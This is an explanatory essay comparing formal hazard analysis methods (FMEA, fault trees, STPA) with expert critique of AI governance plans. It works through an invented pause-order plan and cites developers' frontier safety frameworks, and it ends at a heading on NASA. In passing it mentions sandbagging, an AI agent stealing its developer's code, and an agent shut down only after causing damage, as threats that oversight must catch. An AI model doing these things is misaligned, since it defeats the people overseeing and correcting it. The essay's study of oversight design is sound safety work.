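# Does formal hazard analysis add insight beyond expert critique of AI governance plans?

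## What are hazard analysis and expert critique, and what counts as added insight?

Hazard analysis is a family of engineering procedures for finding ways a system can reach a dangerous state. Engineers use them on aircraft, railways and cars, preferably before the system is built. In recent years a few researchers have applied these procedures to AI governance plans, meaning the laws, treaty proposals, company policies and strategies that set out who must do what to keep AI development safe. The more usual way to find flaws in such a plan is expert critique, in which knowledgeable people read it and write down their concerns without following a set procedure.

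Hazard analysis and expert critique can produce quite different lists of problems from much the same material. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on dangerous AI capabilities and the safeguards they trigger. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of version 3.1 of that company's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), judged the update an improvement overall. But it called the new governance section "thin" and complained that the company still relied on its own judgement with limited accountability to outsiders. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (June 2026) instead used the published frameworks of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, along with risk reports and enacted regulation, to model a generic developer. The model sets out who the controllers are, what each may order, and what feedback each should receive. The paper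 then checked the model for incomplete control loops, inadequate responsibilities and poor coordination. Somebody who already has the reviewer's list may well ask what the hazard analysis adds.

### Three methods and their ideas of an accident

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) comes from the engineering of electromechanical equipment. The analyst breaks a system into elements and asks how each can fail and what would happen if it did. The analyst then records the causes, effects and safeguards in a table, usually with scores that show what to fix first. FMEA is based on the idea that accidents start when a part fails. Leveson and Thomas (2018), who wrote the handbook for a rival method, say this works only if the parts operate independently, behave the same alone as they do in the whole, and do not affect one another through feedback. Those conditions fit a pump fairly well, but not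 a safety team whose budget depends on the executive it is supposed to restrain.

A fault tree works backward from one unwanted event. The analyst identifies the combinations of causes that could produce the event and draws them as a branching diagram joined by "and" and "or". A minimal cut set is a combination that is enough to produce the event but would not be if any cause were removed. The method comes from the same engineering tradition as FMEA and also treats accidents as the result of failures, but it links those failures in chains. In their handbook, Leveson and Thomas give the example of a tank that bursts after moisture gets in, the metal corrodes and weakens, and the pressure reaches a certain level. Preventing any one of these steps would prevent the explosion. Engineers who know how often each step occurs can also calculate the probability of an explosion, provided the failures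 follow a stable statistical pattern. Leveson and Thomas point out that software and people do not follow such a pattern.

Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is a newer method based on systems theory, which engineers first used for the missile and early-warning systems of the 1950s and 1960s. The analyst draws a control structure, a map of who controls what and what feedback they receive, and asks how each control action could be unsafe. In STPA, accidents result from inadequate control, which can happen even when every part works as designed. Leveson and Thomas give the example of the Mars Polar Lander, whose legs produced false sensor signals as they unfolded. This was normal behaviour, but nobody had written it into the software requirements. The software treated the signals as a touchdown and shut off the descent engines 40 metres above the surface.

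STPA is the easiest of the three to apply to institutions, since a controller can be a committee as well as a computer. In *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, Dobbe (2022) argues that analysts of AI have to consider institutions anyway, because a system's designers rarely control all the conditions that lead to an accident, so somebody must also assign responsibilities in the institutions around it. Dobbe lists four things that any controller needs: a goal, the power to act, a view of what is going on, and a correct model of the process it controls. Someone with no engineering knowledge can check a regulator against this list. A regulator that can fine a company but never sees its test results has a goal and the power to act, but it can't see what is going on, so its model of the process will probably be wrong.

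### How experts review governance plans now

Outsiders mostly write commentaries on the frameworks that developers publish. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares the frameworks of twelve developers. A good example of a commentary is *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a response to the third version of Anthropic's framework by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. GovAI valued the new public reports, noted that these still rest largely on self-reporting, and worried that other companies would use the update as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. That last worry does not follow from any clause in Anthropic's text, but depends on some knowledge of how AI companies watch each other.

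Grading is a more structured form of critique. Experts score several frameworks against the same criteria. This makes the frameworks comparable, but it steers the experts towards weaknesses that the people who wrote the criteria already had in mind.

Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, examined how four large developers described their search for hazards. The developers described workshops and exercises with experts, internal discussions and expert forecasting, but no systematic method.

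Researchers also survey large groups of experts. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a Delphi study, a survey in which participants answer in rounds and can revise their views after seeing those of the group. Its 272 participants considered governance failure among other risks. One commented anonymously that so many AI systems depend on a few huge computing providers that a breakdown in governance could spread across several ecosystems at once. This participant noticed an interaction between institutions, which unaided experts supposedly miss, without drawing a diagram. But the comment is far too general to show a drafter which sentence to change.

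In the newest arrangement, critics work inside the company they assess. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside organisations would evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring on site. These reviewers can learn things that no public document contains, but they may still need a method for searching.

Mylius wrote in September 2025, and developers revise their frameworks often, so it is worth checking the current ones for a stated method.

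Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, sets out a fairly demanding programme of expert critique. In-house experts assess the risks and draft a report, colleagues check it for "methodological weaknesses, analytical gaps" and similar flaws, and the chief executive and a designated officer decide whether the result is adequate. Anthropic promises to publish its criteria for choosing which threats to assess. It is also working towards regular outside review, which it describes as an experiment because no established organisations or procedures exist for it. These reviewers must comment on the quality of the reasoning, state where they disagree and recommend ways to reduce risk. However, the policy's sections on risk reports and governance do not specify a procedure for finding hazards.

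Google DeepMind comes closer, at least in its vocabulary. A post about its framework described its risk identification as "systematic" (Google DeepMind, 2025). The framework itself mentions internal risk taxonomies, internal expertise and outside research, which are sources of ideas, but it does not specify how to use them. The exception is how the company sets its capability thresholds. It analyses the main foreseeable paths by which a model could cause severe harm, then works out the smallest set of capabilities the model would need. A safety engineer would recognise this as fault-tree reasoning, though the company does not use the term.

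OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European law, claims that the company uses "a variety of structured processes" to identify risks. The section on identifying risks names none of these processes and describes a "holistic" assessment that draws on internal research and outside advice. Staff do have to record foreseeable conditions under which their case for a model's safety would stop holding, a practice hazard analysts would approve of. The company's older policy, the Preparedness Framework, is still changing. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* listed areas for which OpenAI was still developing threat models, such as sandbagging, where a model underperforms on purpose. In August, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting the policy after a model came near a critical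 threshold for cyber capabilities.

So the gap Mylius described remains in these documents, though OpenAI has since moved towards more structure. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that structured safety documentation should be a condition for continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this documentation would be a safety case, a structured argument from evidence about the risks of a system, but OpenAI calls that an aspiration for now. Unlike a hazard analysis, a safety case is meant to show that a system is acceptably safe, and it can only address hazards that somebody has already identified.

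A further gap, which matters more here, is that the developers' procedures are mainly for finding out how a *model* could do harm, for instance by helping someone make a biological weapon. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) observe in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that many frameworks concentrate on the capabilities and tendencies of models and pay less systematic attention to the context of deployment. How the *framework* could fail is a separate question, and a developer with an excellent method for finding model hazards could have no method for answering it. For example, an officer may lack the authority to stop a launch, or a warning may go to a committee that meets once a quarter.

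### Four meanings of added insight

Suppose a rule requires a developer to pause training when tests reveal a dangerous capability, and reviewers have objected that the pause could come too late. An analyst then applies one of the three methods to the same rule.

The analyst might find a weakness that nobody had named, for example that the rule doesn't assign anyone to decide when training may resume. Most people probably mean this when they ask about added insight. It is hard to prove that nobody had named a weakness, because a point missing from every published critique may be widely discussed among the company's staff.

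The analyst might instead find a new cause of a known weakness. For example, reviewers may already have objected that the pause would come late, and the analyst might trace the delay to tests that only run once training is over. The drafters would then know what to rewrite, which they couldn't learn from the objection alone. Mylius mostly claims this kind of insight. The demonstration uses a threat from earlier work, in which a company's own AI agent steals its code, and proposes new causal factors behind it.

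A third possible gain is evidence that the search was thorough. If a written critique doesn't mention a rule, the reviewer may have found it sound or may have skipped the page. A completed hazard analysis records where the analyst looked and found nothing. Ziosi and colleagues similarly want a risk register, an organisation's list of identified risks, to document the scope, assumptions and methods behind it. But the same paper repeats a warning that taxonomies of AI risk can convey a misleading sense of completeness. A table with every cell filled can do the same. It shows that the analyst asked each question about each item in the model, but an institution the analyst left out of the model has no row.

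Finally, the analysis might change a decision, such as when the company moves its tests earlier or a legislature adds a clause. An old finding can count in this sense, for example if a board ignored it in blog posts but acts on it when it sees a diagram. Mylius argues that control diagrams help decision-makers quickly understand a system they do not know well. But the new decision may not be better, and people may defer to a diagram because it looks technical.

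Advocates of hazard analysis can end up defending its thoroughness when sceptics want to know whether it finds anything new. Mylius gives two answers to the objection that existing processes may already be sufficient. The first is that unsystematic methods risk overlooking interactions and organisational factors. The second is that even if they overlook nothing, STPA adds traceability, the ability to trace each finding to its source, which makes the analysis easier to update. Both may be right, but only the first addresses a sceptic who asked for a new weakness, and it identifies a risk of blind spots without showing an actual one.

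### Why a longer list may be no better

Recall is the share of a plan's real weaknesses that a review finds. A false alarm is a reported weakness that the plan does not have. Some invented numbers show how improving recall can also increase false alarms.

Suppose a plan has 20 real weaknesses. A reviewer lists 10 worries, of which 8 are real, so the reviewer's recall is 40%, with 2 false alarms. An analyst lists 60 items, of which 12 are real, so the analyst's recall is 60%, with 48 false alarms. If 7 of the real weaknesses are on both lists, the analyst has added 5 to what the reviewer found, and someone had to read 60 items to get them. Whether that was worth the time depends on what the 5 are.

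Structured methods tend to produce long lists. STPA lists four standard ways a control action can be unsafe, so a plan with 30 control actions produces 120 questions without requiring any insight. Many of the answers will be true but trivial, so importance is needed as a third measure. A short critique that identifies one way for a dangerous model to pass every check is more valuable than a long table of minor problems such as late memos.

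In practice nobody knows the true number of weaknesses, which is 20 in this example. Researchers can get around this by planting known weaknesses in a plan, or by waiting for real failures and checking what each review had predicted. Estimating the total from the overlap between two reviews can give too low a number when both people find the obvious problems and miss the obscure ones, because the formula assumes that their misses are unrelated. Here, the analyst caught 7 of the reviewer's 8 real findings. If the analyst caught seven-eighths of all the weaknesses, the 12 real items on the analyst's list would imply a total of 12 ÷ (7/8), or about 14. The two lists together hold 13, so the search looks almost finished when 7 weaknesses remain.

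Published claims for hazard analysis rarely include all of these measures. Leveson and Thomas, who have an obvious stake in the result, state that in every comparison STPA found all the causal scenarios that older methods found and many more. Those older methods are fault trees, a relative of FMEA and two other formal techniques. Even if the claim is true, it doesn't show how STPA compares with a knowledgeable person working without a formal method, and a count of extra scenarios leaves out false alarms. Mylius recommends that companies run a pilot and judge it by the novelty of the scenarios it finds, the severity of the losses and the cost. That is a sensible start, but novelty favours whichever method is used second. A critic who read the finished STPA table would probably find something new as well, so a fair test has to count what each side missed.

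### What the two sides believe

People who favour structured methods think that expert readers predictably overlook certain kinds of weakness, including those that arise from interactions. Leveson and Thomas describe a car rental company in Washington state whose anti-theft device disabled any of its cars that moved while the engine was off. When the cars travelled by ferry, the ferry's movement triggered the device, and the ferry system stood still until enough tow trucks arrived. An expert on car theft could have approved the device, and an expert on ferries might never have heard of it. Governance plans could fail in many similar ways, because each body's rules depend on assumptions about what the other bodies will do.

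Another kind of added insight is identifying duties that nobody owns. A critic responds to what a plan says, and so can miss a duty it leaves out. In gap analysis, the analyst looks for the person or body responsible for each safety requirement and records a finding wherever there is none.

Dobbe's supporting example is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud, partly by using a system that classified people by risk. Dobbe argues that analysts would naturally have identified the hazard if their model had included the effect of a wrong accusation on a family. This is plausible, but it relies on hindsight, because it assumes that an analyst would have thought to include the families, which the officials had failed to do.

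The sceptic starts from that last point, arguing that a blank table contains no knowledge and that the analyst can only enter what experts already know. The advocates' own procedures partly support this. In the pilot that Mylius proposes, the analysts first question people who know the system in depth, because they could not otherwise draw an accurate control structure. If none of those people realises that the board never reads the safety reports, the diagram will wrongly show the reports informing the board. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* relies on public documents, which allow it to study developers from outside but leave the way the systems actually run "largely opaque".

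The choice of boundary can also cause an analysis to miss problems. Dobbe advises analysts to draw it around conditions the designers have some control over, which is good advice for anyone who wants usable requirements. But an analyst who followed it strictly could leave out rival companies, which Anthropic does not control, and so miss GovAI's worry that they would use Anthropic's update as an excuse. A critic does not have to draw a boundary, and can object that the whole plan rests on a mistake about the outside world.

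Hazard analysis can add insight even if experts already know the facts it draws on, as the sceptic seems mostly right to say. People can know two facts for years without putting them together. If one employee knows that the tests take three weeks and another knows that launches get two weeks' notice, neither may realise that the tests could finish too late until someone asks a question that needs both facts. If the prompts of a hazard analysis make people combine what they know in this way, the analysis adds insight. Whether the prompts do this better than an equal number of hours of free reading and argument is an empirical question. Even if they do, the benefit may not all be specific to STPA. Mylius concedes that other systematic approaches might arrive at similar results, so the benefit could come from anything that makes experts go through a plan line by line.

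## What does each method find in the same simple governance plan?

We can see what the prompts of a hazard analysis do by applying each method to the same short plan and noting where each finding comes from. The invented plan below has four rules. Day 0 is the day a developer finishes testing a new model.

1. The developer tests each new model for dangerous capabilities. If the result is above a fixed threshold, the developer must report it to a government agency by day 14.
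2. An auditor, whom the developer pays, checks the result and confirms or corrects it by day 28.
3. The agency may order a pause at any time up to day 58. During a pause the developer may not offer the model to anyone.
4. The developer may deploy the model from day 21.

The auditor checks every result, including the reassuring ones, and the agency may act on a warning from either the developer or the auditor. The full plan is cruder than any real law, but it has the expected parts: a test, a report, a second opinion and an agency with the power to stop things.

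### What a competent critic would say

The comparison is only fair if the critic is good. A good critic would probably start by pointing out that the developer could game the test, since it designs and runs the test and has a lot of money at stake in the result. The developer could train the model on similar questions until the scores look harmless, or run the test in a way that doesn't reveal what the model can do.

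The auditor is an equally obvious target for criticism. An auditor that condemns a client's model may lose the client, and other developers will hear about it. The critic would say that the auditor is not independent and that someone other than the developer should pay for the audit.

The agency needs specialists who can follow a technical dispute about test results, but AI companies want to hire the same people and can pay them more. If three cases arrive at once, a small office could easily use up the 30 days it has after the auditor's deadline without deciding any of them.

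The critic would also notice the word "may" in rule 3. A minister worried about investment could pressure the agency not to act just when the plan needs it to, and the agency could give in without breaking any rule.

These are good objections, and even on their own they would give a drafter several remedies to work on: tests that outsiders design, public money for the auditor, a bigger budget for the agency and a duty to act.

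### Failure mode and effects analysis

In *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012) divide FMEA into five steps. A team chooses a process, usually a risky one, and recruits members from the professions involved. The members draw the process as a flowchart and list how each step can fail, with the causes and effects. They score every failure and finally recommend changes.

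A part can fail in more than one way, and each way needs its own row. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) describes two amplifiers that work in parallel. If one cuts out, the other keeps working, but if one short-circuits, the whole system fails. In the invented plan, the auditor could approve a dangerous model or reject a safe one, and these mistakes hurt different people.

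The team scores each failure on severity (how bad the result could be), occurrence (how likely the failure is), and detectability (how hard the failure is to notice). The scales usually run from 1 to 10, with 10 as the worst. Multiplying the three scores gives the priority number, which can be as high as 1,000. A full table for this plan might have 20 rows. Here are four of them, with invented scores.

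| Step | How it fails | Cause | Effect | Existing safeguard | Severity | Occurrence | Detectability | Priority number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test | The test misses a dangerous capability | The developer has tuned the model to pass | The developer sends no report | The auditor's check | 9 | 4 | 3 | 108 |
| Report | The report arrives after day 14 | Staff dispute whether the result counts as dangerous | The agency has less time | None | 5 | 6 | 5 | 150 |
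| Audit | The auditor clears a dangerous model | The auditor wants to keep the client | The agency gets conflicting advice | The developer's own report | 8 | 4 | 5 | 160 |
| Order | The agency issues no order | Too few staff, or political pressure | The dangerous model stays in use | None | 10 | 4 | 2 | 80 |

Most of this repeats what the critic said. The late report is new, and it is plausible because a company's staff could argue for weeks about whether a borderline score counts. But it is a fairly small problem compared with the others.

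The agency's failure to act has the highest severity but the lowest priority number, because anyone can see that the agency has done nothing. In a factory it makes sense to worry less about a visible fault, because somebody will fix it, but here nobody else has the power to correct the failure. Suppose the team decides that detectability should mean the chance that someone notices the failure *and corrects it*, and changes the detectability score from 2 to 8. The priority number becomes 10 × 4 × 8 = 320, and the agency's failure moves from last place to first. The order of the list therefore depends on how the team defines detectability. Shebl and colleagues raise a separate objection, that such scores are only ranks and multiplying them is not meaningful.

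The table also has no row for the case in which the developer and the auditor both miss the danger, because FMEA, as NASA notes, covers single faults and their effects but not combinations of faults. The safeguard against a bad test is the auditor's check, and the safeguard against a bad audit is the developer's report, so each failure looks tolerable as long as the other doesn't happen.

NASA also warns users of such tables against "mistaking form for substance", which happens when a project becomes an exercise in filling out forms. This could easily happen with an FMEA of this plan. A team could spend an afternoon arguing about whether to give the auditor a 4 or a 5 and learn nothing that the critic hadn't told them.

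### The fault tree

Engineers at Bell Laboratories developed fault trees in the early 1960s to analyse the Minuteman missile (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015, *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*). Each tree covers a single disaster, so the choice of disaster matters a good deal. The Minuteman analysts drew only three trees, each for an unwanted event such as the accidental ignition of a motor. NASA reports that these were enough for a complete overview of a very complex system.

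NASA sets out eight steps for fault tree analysis. The analyst states the objective, defines the unwanted event at the top of the tree, and then sets the scope, the level of detail and the ground rules, such as how to name events. The analyst then draws the tree, evaluates it and interprets the results for the decision-maker.

For the invented plan, the top event can be "a dangerous model is in use with no pause order". A fault tree describes a system at one moment, so the analyst also has to pick a date. Day 59 seems natural because the agency's power to order a pause has just run out. The tree can stop at whole organisations and ignore individual staff.

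The analyst works down in small steps, identifying the immediate causes at each one. The top event has an AND gate because it requires both that the developer has deployed a dangerous model and that the agency has issued no order. Rule 4 permits deployment, so the analyst can take the deployment as given and concentrate on the missing order. Below the missing order is an OR gate, because the agency may have had no warning, or it may have had a warning and done nothing.

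For the agency to have no warning, both the developer and the auditor must fail to warn it, which calls for another AND gate. Each of them can fail to warn by missing the danger or by keeping quiet about it, and the agency can do nothing because it lacks staff or because it prefers not to act. That leaves six basic events at the bottom of the tree:

- A: the developer's test misses the danger
- B: the developer sees the danger and does not report it
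- C: the auditor's check misses the danger
- D: the auditor sees the danger and does not report it
- E: the agency lacks the staff to decide by day 58
- F: the agency decides against a pause

In symbols, with a plus sign for "or" and multiplication for "and":

No order = E + F + (A + B)(C + D)

Multiplying out the brackets gives AC + AD + BC + BD. The minimal cut sets are therefore E alone, F alone, and the pairs AC, AD, BC and BD.

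According to NASA, a single event that can cause the top event by itself is often a weak link. Both such events in this tree are failures by the agency. The critic already knew that the agency might lack staff or courage, but the critic's list gave no reason to treat these worries as more urgent than the rest. In the tree, a failure by the developer causes harm only if the auditor also fails, while a failure by the agency is enough by itself. The FMEA's original scores had ranked the agency last.

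#### Two safeguards that share a test

So far the plan seems to have two chances to catch a dangerous model. But rule 2 doesn't specify which test the auditor uses. An auditor on a fixed fee has a good reason to rerun the developer's test, since writing a new one is expensive. Assume the auditor does this, and that a flaw in the test is the only reason why either of them would miss the danger. Then events A and C are really one event. Call it X, for a test that cannot detect the danger. The bracketed part of the formula becomes:

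(X + B)(X + D) = X + XB + XD + BD = X + BD

The terms XB and XD drop out because X is enough on its own. The minimal cut sets are now {X}, {E}, {F} and {B, D}. A flawed test can therefore cause harm without the second mistake that was previously required.

Suppose, for illustration, that the developer and the auditor would each miss one dangerous model in ten. If their mistakes are unrelated, both miss one model in a hundred, but if they use the same test, both miss the same one in ten. Hardware can fail in a similar way. NASA gives the example of identical valves that all fail together because of one manufacturing defect, and says that such a common cause can "negate a redundancy".

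This is the fault tree's best result. The critic complained that the auditor was not independent, but was thinking of money. Public funding might make the auditor more willing to speak up, which would help with event D. It would do nothing about X, because an honest auditor with a bad test finds nothing to be honest about. The drafters need a separate rule that makes the auditor use a test of its own. (The pair B and D may also have a common cause, since the developer's revenue pays both its own staff and the auditor. That comes closer to what the critic meant.)

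The same algebra shows what would be enough to prevent the top event. The drafters must rule out X, E and F, and either B or D. NASA calls each such combination a minimal path set. If the drafters could guarantee that the auditor always speaks up, they would not also need to prevent the developer's silence.

A fault tree covers only its own top event, and within that only the causes the analyst considers realistic. A developer that ignores a pause order does not appear in this tree, because in the top event there is no order to ignore. The tree also handles partial failures badly, because every event in it either happens or doesn't. It has no good place for an agency that pauses the model for new customers but lets existing ones keep it.

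### STPA: losses, hazards and the control structure

STPA begins with what people want to avoid losing. Leveson and Thomas define a loss as involving something of value to a stakeholder, and a hazard as a state of the system that will lead to a loss in some worst-case environment. In this plan the losses might be:

- L1: people die or suffer injury.
- L2: people go without the benefits of a safe model.

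The corresponding hazards are a dangerous model in use (H1, which can lead to L1) and a safe model under a pause (H2, which can lead to L2). Listing L2 is useful because an analyst who lists only L1 will end up recommending that nobody ever deploy any model.

Leveson and Thomas advise against using the word "unsafe" in a hazard, because it hides the condition that makes the system unsafe. "Dangerous" has the same problem. The plan defines it only as "above the threshold", so H1 should read "a model whose test result is above the threshold is in use". An analyst who has written that down can hardly avoid asking what happens if the threshold is wrong.

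The analyst then inverts each hazard to get a safety constraint. H1 becomes the constraint that no model above the threshold may be in use. The handbook also suggests an "if" version: if a hazard occurs anyway, somebody must detect it and limit the damage. For this plan, that means somebody must be able to take a dangerous model out of use whenever the danger is discovered. But the agency's power ends on day 58. If a researcher discovers on day 90 that the model can help people make a weapon, nobody in the plan has the authority to order a pause.

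The analyst next models the control structure. For a real institution, they could draw on interviews and technical documents, as *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) suggests for the algorithms that public bodies use. This plan is invented, so the analyst has only its text to work from.

By convention, arrows in the diagram point down for authority and up for feedback. The agency goes at the top, with an arrow down to the developer for ordering a pause. The developer has arrows down to the model for testing, deploying and withdrawing it. Test results go up from the model to the developer, and the developer's report goes up to the agency.

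The auditor is harder to place. It belongs under the developer, which can at least hire and dismiss it, even though it sends its findings to the agency. The agency can't hire it, dismiss it or tell it what to test. The critic had already pointed out that the developer pays the auditor. The diagram also shows that the agency has no authority over the body it depends on for a second opinion. This suggests an alternative to public funding, in which the agency could choose the auditor and the developer would still pay.

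Having two bodies look for the same danger also creates a risk. Leveson (2012) warns in *Engineering a Safer World* that when several groups control one process, each may assume that another is doing the job. The developer could rush the test and the auditor could rush the check of it, each relying on the other to find the danger.

### Gap analysis

When an institution already exists or has a written design, *Engineering a Safer World* recommends matching its safety requirements early to the people responsible for them. The first few requirements in the plan are easy to match. The developer tests and reports, the auditor checks, and the agency decides. But the constraints from H1 and H2 imply jobs beyond these.

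Someone has to update the threshold, but nobody has this job. Testing methods and models change, so a threshold that was sensible when the legislature passed the law may be too high or too low two years later. The analysis can also help whoever eventually gets the job, since Mylius suggests that analysts use the capabilities behind the unsafe actions and scenarios they identify to work out where thresholds are needed.

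Someone has to check that the developer obeys a pause, most obviously the agency. But the plan gives the agency no right to inspect anything and requires no reports from the developer once a pause has begun. Leveson and Thomas stress that a control structure "does not assume obedience", so an arrow labelled "order a pause" means only that the agency can send the order.

Finally, the plan lets the agency order a pause but has no rule for ending one. A developer that fixes the problem in a week might have to wait indefinitely, which is H2. Or it might decide for itself that the pause is over, which brings back H1. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* found similar gaps in companies' published frameworks.

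None of this takes any technical knowledge of AI, though it does depend on having the right list of requirements.

### Four questions about the pause order

An unsafe control action is an action that leads to a hazard because it is missing, wrong, mistimed or of the wrong duration. The analyst takes each control action in turn and asks about all four. For "order a pause", the answers might be:

1. *Missing.* The agency does not order a pause while a model above the threshold is in use (H1).
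2. *Wrong.* The agency pauses a safe model because of a false alarm (H2). Or it pauses one version of a dangerous model while the developer is offering a slightly different version (H1).
3. *Mistimed.* The agency orders a pause after the developer has already deployed a model above the threshold (H1).
4. *Wrong duration.* The pause ends before the developer has fixed the problem (H1), or continues long afterwards (H2).

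The case where no order is given repeats the critic's point about staff and political will. The case where an order covers the wrong version of a model is new, and companies that update their models every few weeks would soon run into it. The question of how long a pause should last leads back to the plan's failure to say who may lift one.

Leveson and Thomas describe the four categories as provably complete. Even if they are right, an analyst who never thinks of "lift a pause" as an action will not check it against those categories.

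The handbook also tells analysts to record an unsafe action even when a safeguard exists against it, because the safeguard may not work. The FMEA team did nearly the opposite when it gave the developer's test a reassuring 3 for detectability because of the auditor.

#### Why an order would come too late

The last step is to work backward from an unsafe action to its causes. In the mistimed action, the agency orders a pause on day 58, but the developer had already deployed the model on day 21.

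One cause is the procedure itself. Rule 3 gives the agency until day 58, and an official who handles cases in deadline order is doing nothing wrong. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* identified the same kind of cause in its model of a generic AI company, where the safety team shuts down an AI agent only after the agent has done damage. The paper uses the term "procedural delay" for cases where the people in charge see that they need to act, but the organisation's way of deciding takes too long.

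Another cause is late information. If the developer's test misses the danger, the first warning comes from the auditor, perhaps as late as day 28. The developer may have deployed the model a week before that.

A third cause is that the official's beliefs may be out of date. The official may think the model is still in the developer's laboratory and that there is no hurry. The plan would not correct this belief, because it does not require the developer to tell the agency when it deploys the model. The critic did not mention this problem and the earlier steps did not reveal it, but one more sentence in rule 4 would fix it.

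*Engineering a Safer World* lists ordinary human reasons why an official might approve an unsafe exemption from a technical rule: poor information, poor training, pressure from the programme, lack of support from managers and lack of time. All of these could also slow down a pause. Most of them are the critic's worries about the agency in different words.

The analyst must also consider orders that the agency gives on time but nobody carries out. If the developer has sent copies of the model to business customers who run it on their own computers, the developer can obey the order completely and the model will still be in use.

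### The 37 days

The dates in the plan are enough to show the worst of the timing problem.

| Day | What the plan permits or requires |
|---|---|
| 0 | The developer finishes the test |
| 14 | Last day for the developer's report |
| 21 | First day on which the developer may deploy |
| 28 | Last day for the auditor's check |
| 58 | Last day for a pause order |

A dangerous model deployed on day 21 can be in use for 37 days before the latest permitted order on day 58, even if nobody cheats, misses a deadline or gives in to pressure. The agency could act sooner. If it receives the developer's report on day 14, it has a week before deployment, but the plan doesn't require it to act in that time. If the first warning comes from the auditor on day 28, the model is already in use.

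The FMEA could hardly have found this flaw, because its rows list ways a step can fail, and here every step works. The fault tree missed it because the analyst set the top event on day 59, when it can occur only if somebody has failed. On day 40, a dangerous model can be in use with no pause order even though everyone has followed the rules. An analyst who had picked day 40 would have noticed at once that the tree needed no faults, and a more careful analyst might have tried several dates. STPA requires the analyst to consider the timing of every control action, so finding the flaw did not depend on picking the right date, although somebody still had to look up the dates and calculate the time between them.

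Even with the critic's remedies of better tests, an independent auditor, a larger staff and a firm duty to act by day 58, the agency could leave a dangerous model in use for 37 days.

The drafters could repair the plan by forbidding deployment until the auditor has finished and, if the developer or the auditor has raised a warning, until the agency has cleared the model. Moving the agency's deadline to day 21 instead would not work, because the auditor may not finish until day 28. Under the new rule, a model with no warnings would wait at most seven days longer than it does now. A model with a warning could wait 37 days longer, needlessly if the warning is false, so the drafters would have to weigh L2 against L1.

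This repair also changes what happens when the agency is short of staff. Under the original rules, the model stays in use if the agency can't reach a decision, whereas under the repair the developer would have to wait for clearance. The critic would still be right that the agency is understaffed, but the shortage would no longer endanger the public, and the developer would have a strong reason to want the agency better funded.

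### Comparing the lists

The table below compares the findings with the critic's four objections. "Sharpened" means the critic had raised the worry in general terms and the analysis added something a drafter could act on.

| Finding | Method | Compared with the critic |
|---|---|---|
| The developer can game the test | FMEA, fault tree | Already said |
| The auditor may clear a model or keep quiet to please its client | FMEA, fault tree | Already said |
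| The agency may lack the staff to decide | FMEA, fault tree, STPA | Already said |
| The agency may choose not to act | FMEA, fault tree, STPA | Already said |
| One flawed test defeats both the developer and the auditor | Fault tree | Sharpened |
| The agency has no authority over the auditor | STPA | Sharpened |
| The report may be late because staff dispute the result | FMEA | New, but minor |
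| A dangerous model can be in use for 37 days before the latest order | STPA | New |
| An order may name the wrong version | STPA | New |
| Nobody can order a pause after day 58 | STPA | New |
| Nobody has to tell the agency about deployment | STPA | New |
| Nobody updates the threshold | Gap analysis | New |
| Nobody checks that the developer obeys a pause | Gap analysis | New |
| Nobody may lift a pause | Gap analysis | New |

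By this count, the critic had already made four of the 14 points, and the methods sharpened two and added eight. This score should not be taken seriously, even though it strongly favors hazard analysis, because the plan is invented. An invented plan can show how findings arise, but not how often. Whoever invents it can leave out exactly the clauses that gap analysis looks for, and also decides how clever the critic is.

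A different critic would change how several rows are classified. Anyone who compared the four dates could have found the 37 days, and a lawyer who drafts regulations would probably ask who may lift an order before asking anything about AI. The shared test could equally count as new, since the critic's complaint was about money. The structured methods have an advantage here because an analyst who works through every question has to consider lateness and ownership, while a critic might not.

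Five of the eight new findings concern a power or duty that the plan leaves out, as advocates of hazard analysis would expect. The new findings are also easy to fix, usually with one clause. The critic's four objections are harder to fix. One is a lack of political will, which no clause can supply, and the three methods did little more than copy that objection into a box or a row. A drafter who fixed all eight new findings but ignored the critic's objections would still have a plan that depended on a weak agency and a test the developer can game.

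The result also depends on who does the analysis. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* acknowledges that different analysts working from the same sources would plausibly draw different control structures and find different hazards. The table has no row on appeals, for example, but an analyst who had included the courts would have asked whether a developer can appeal against a pause and whether it may keep the model in use during the appeal.

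*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) concedes that no hazard analysis technique is guaranteed to find every hazard. The critic and the analysts all missed at least one in this plan. They assumed the danger begins at deployment, probably because rule 4 mentions it. But the developer's own staff can use the model from day 0, and a pause only stops the developer from offering it to others. An analyst who took "in use" in H1 to include use in the developer's own offices would have found this hazard.

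## What happened when both approaches were applied to real institutions?

The closest thing to a direct test on a real institution took place at NASA in 2005. The agency had planned a new safety oversight body, and two groups looked for weaknesses in the plan at about the same time. NASA's risk experts found about 100 risks through interviews and meetings. A team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), which did not know NASA's results, found about 250 using a control structure and STPA. According to Leveson, who took part in the MIT analysis and reports the comparison in *Engineering a Safer World*, MIT's list included every risk on NASA's.

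An organisation under pressure to launch wanted to give some of its own engineers the power to say no. Its plan had nothing to do with AI, but AI developers will recognise the problem.

### NASA's Independent Technical Authority

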